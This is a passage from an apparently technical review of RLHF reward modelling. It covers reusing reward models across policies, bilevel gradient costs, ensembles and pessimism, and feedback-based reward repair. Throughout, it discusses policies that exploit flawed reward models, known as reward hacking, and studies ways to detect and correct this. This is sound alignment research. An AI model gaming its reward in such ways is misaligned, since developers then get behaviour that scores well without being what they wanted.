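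Baldo and colleagues had less success with a single repair. They added about 15,000 pairs showing known exploits to the 30,000 pairs in their counselling dataset and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new policy exploited it in mostly different ways. But they chose preferred responses that the old reward model scored highly and that contained no listed exploit, so these responses could still contain unlisted ones. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of fresh human labels than of repair based on a list of known faults.

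### One reward model, several uses

A MuZero agent can keep its world model for its own planning, but developers often use one reward model to train several policies, filter data and evaluate results. A reward model that is accurate only on one policy's responses may work poorly for the other uses.

McKinney and colleagues tested whether a learned reward could be reused by freezing it and training a new policy on it from scratch. In half cheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of label collection while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training produced better original policies but worse new ones. With longer training, the comparisons came mostly from high-reward behaviour, so the reward model probably offered little guidance to an untrained policy. Fitting a reward model to the current policy concentrates the data in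 the same way.

Good performance in one setting can also hide a wrong reward function. In a grid-world experiment, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found that a learned reward's outputs differed greatly from the true reward's, yet policies trained on the two earned almost identical returns. The paper describes a change to the environment that would make the learned reward lead to a return of zero.

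The reward model that does best in evaluation may not be the best one for training, even when the policy stays the same. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared successive checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter reward model and found that the most accurate checkpoint on a fixed test was not necessarily the best for training a policy. In another comparison, a policy trained with a specially trained reward model reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reward model was at 542 at the same step. The ranking of the two reward models therefore depended on when training stopped.

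Developers could keep a general reward model for filtering and evaluation and adapt a copy to each policy. Ackermann and colleagues' refits suggest that this need not take many extra resources. The general model would still share errors with each copy, so its evaluation wouldn't be fully independent. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward works only for its own policy doesn't really learn a reward function and is better described as learning a policy from preferences. That distinction doesn't matter if the developer needs only that policy.

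### The cost and noise of differentiating through training

The original bilevel approach needs second derivatives to calculate how a change in the model alters the trained policy. Zeng and colleagues point out that estimating these derivatives requires either access to the transition model or a prohibitive number of samples. Another drawback is that nested algorithms fix the target precision in advance, and running them longer does not improve the result beyond that precision.

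Known transitions remove part of this difficulty in RLHF, but the size of the gradient also varies greatly with the gap between the learned scores. Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy is uniform, and $\beta=0.1$. If the learned scores are equal, raising one of them by a small amount $\delta$ raises that response's probability by about $2.5\,\delta$. If that response already leads by 1, the same change raises its probability by only about $0.00045\,\delta$. The gradient is about 5,500 times larger when the scores are equal. A larger $\beta$ would reduce this variation, but it would also change the policy that the developer is trying to train.

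*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) reports exploding gradients in a related problem, where a leader changes the environment in which another agent learns. Its method estimates the agent's reward from its behaviour and discards the directions that the data determine poorly. This suppressed the explosions and avoided local optima that trapped a version given the true reward, so a more exact gradient can lead to a worse result.

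They also show that potential shaping, which leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, biases the leader's gradient. This bias arises because their leader changes the transitions, which doesn't happen in one-step RLHF. But a similar problem can affect the exact steering term for comparisons. Preference data can't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores, but the policy's expected score includes it, so a change in this constant could look like a benefit of steering. Measuring each score relative to a reference response would remove the problem.

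Some approximations need less computation, such as Zeng and colleagues' penalty method and simplified FPO, which adds one gradient evaluation per sample. But the largest policy tested in either paper had about a billion parameters, so neither paper shows that the approximations remain accurate at the scale of current systems.

### Keeping likelihood and limiting the damage

A developer can also protect the policy from the reward model's errors without changing the loss. One approach, pessimism, lowers a response's score when that score is uncertain. The developer can estimate the uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task, because the models' scores tend to differ where data are scarce.

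In the two-room world, McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models trained on resampled data. Every new policy then did at least as well as the original one, whereas many did substantially worse with a single reward model. The spurious high scores differed between the five models, so averaging partly cancelled them. The ensemble had little effect on the original policies, so evaluating only those would not have shown its benefit.

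Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores was not significantly better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging and a pessimistic rule that takes the lowest score both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the results of pooling all the data.

An ensemble does not protect against errors that its members share. If each of five models has an independent 10% chance of overrating a particular bad response, the lowest score will be too high only once in 100,000 cases. But if the labellers favour long answers, all five models will probably overrate them. Pessimism also penalises good but unfamiliar responses. Bhamidipaty and colleagues likewise argue that avoiding uncertain regions limits generalisation with world models.

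They propose to repair the world model instead, by collecting preferences in the regions where it is most uncertain. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when they chose the starting states at random. In Sokoban, labels collected from random starting states made the pretrained model worse, while labels aimed at uncertain states improved it. Labellers have to judge which trajectory is more realistic, because someone judging success may prefer a trajectory in which the simulated agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall.

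Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, apply targeted repair to reward functions written by hand. They train a policy on the current reward, collect comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and learn a correction $g$ to add to the original reward. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\underset{\text{agree}}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\right]+\lambda_2\,\underset{\text{disagree}}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\right]$$

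Here $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a trajectory $\tau$. The $\lambda_1$ term discourages changes where the original reward already agrees with the label. Where it disagrees, the $\lambda_2$ term discourages changes to the preferred trajectory's reward. Suppose the original reward gives an exploit 10 and the preferred behaviour 6. Raising the 6 or lowering the 10 could fix the order, but the loss favours lowering the 10. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this method matched or beat methods that learn a reward from scratch or repair the original reward in other ways, and it needed substantially fewer preferences to perform well.

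This loss keeps the likelihood term but adds a simple form of decision-awareness. Training pushes the policy toward trajectories that the reward overrates, whereas the policy may only miss those it underrates. A developer can account for that asymmetry without knowing the true reward, but the penalty helps most when the original reward mostly overrates trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore reduce both penalties over successive rounds, so that the labels can eventually override the assumption that the original reward is too high.
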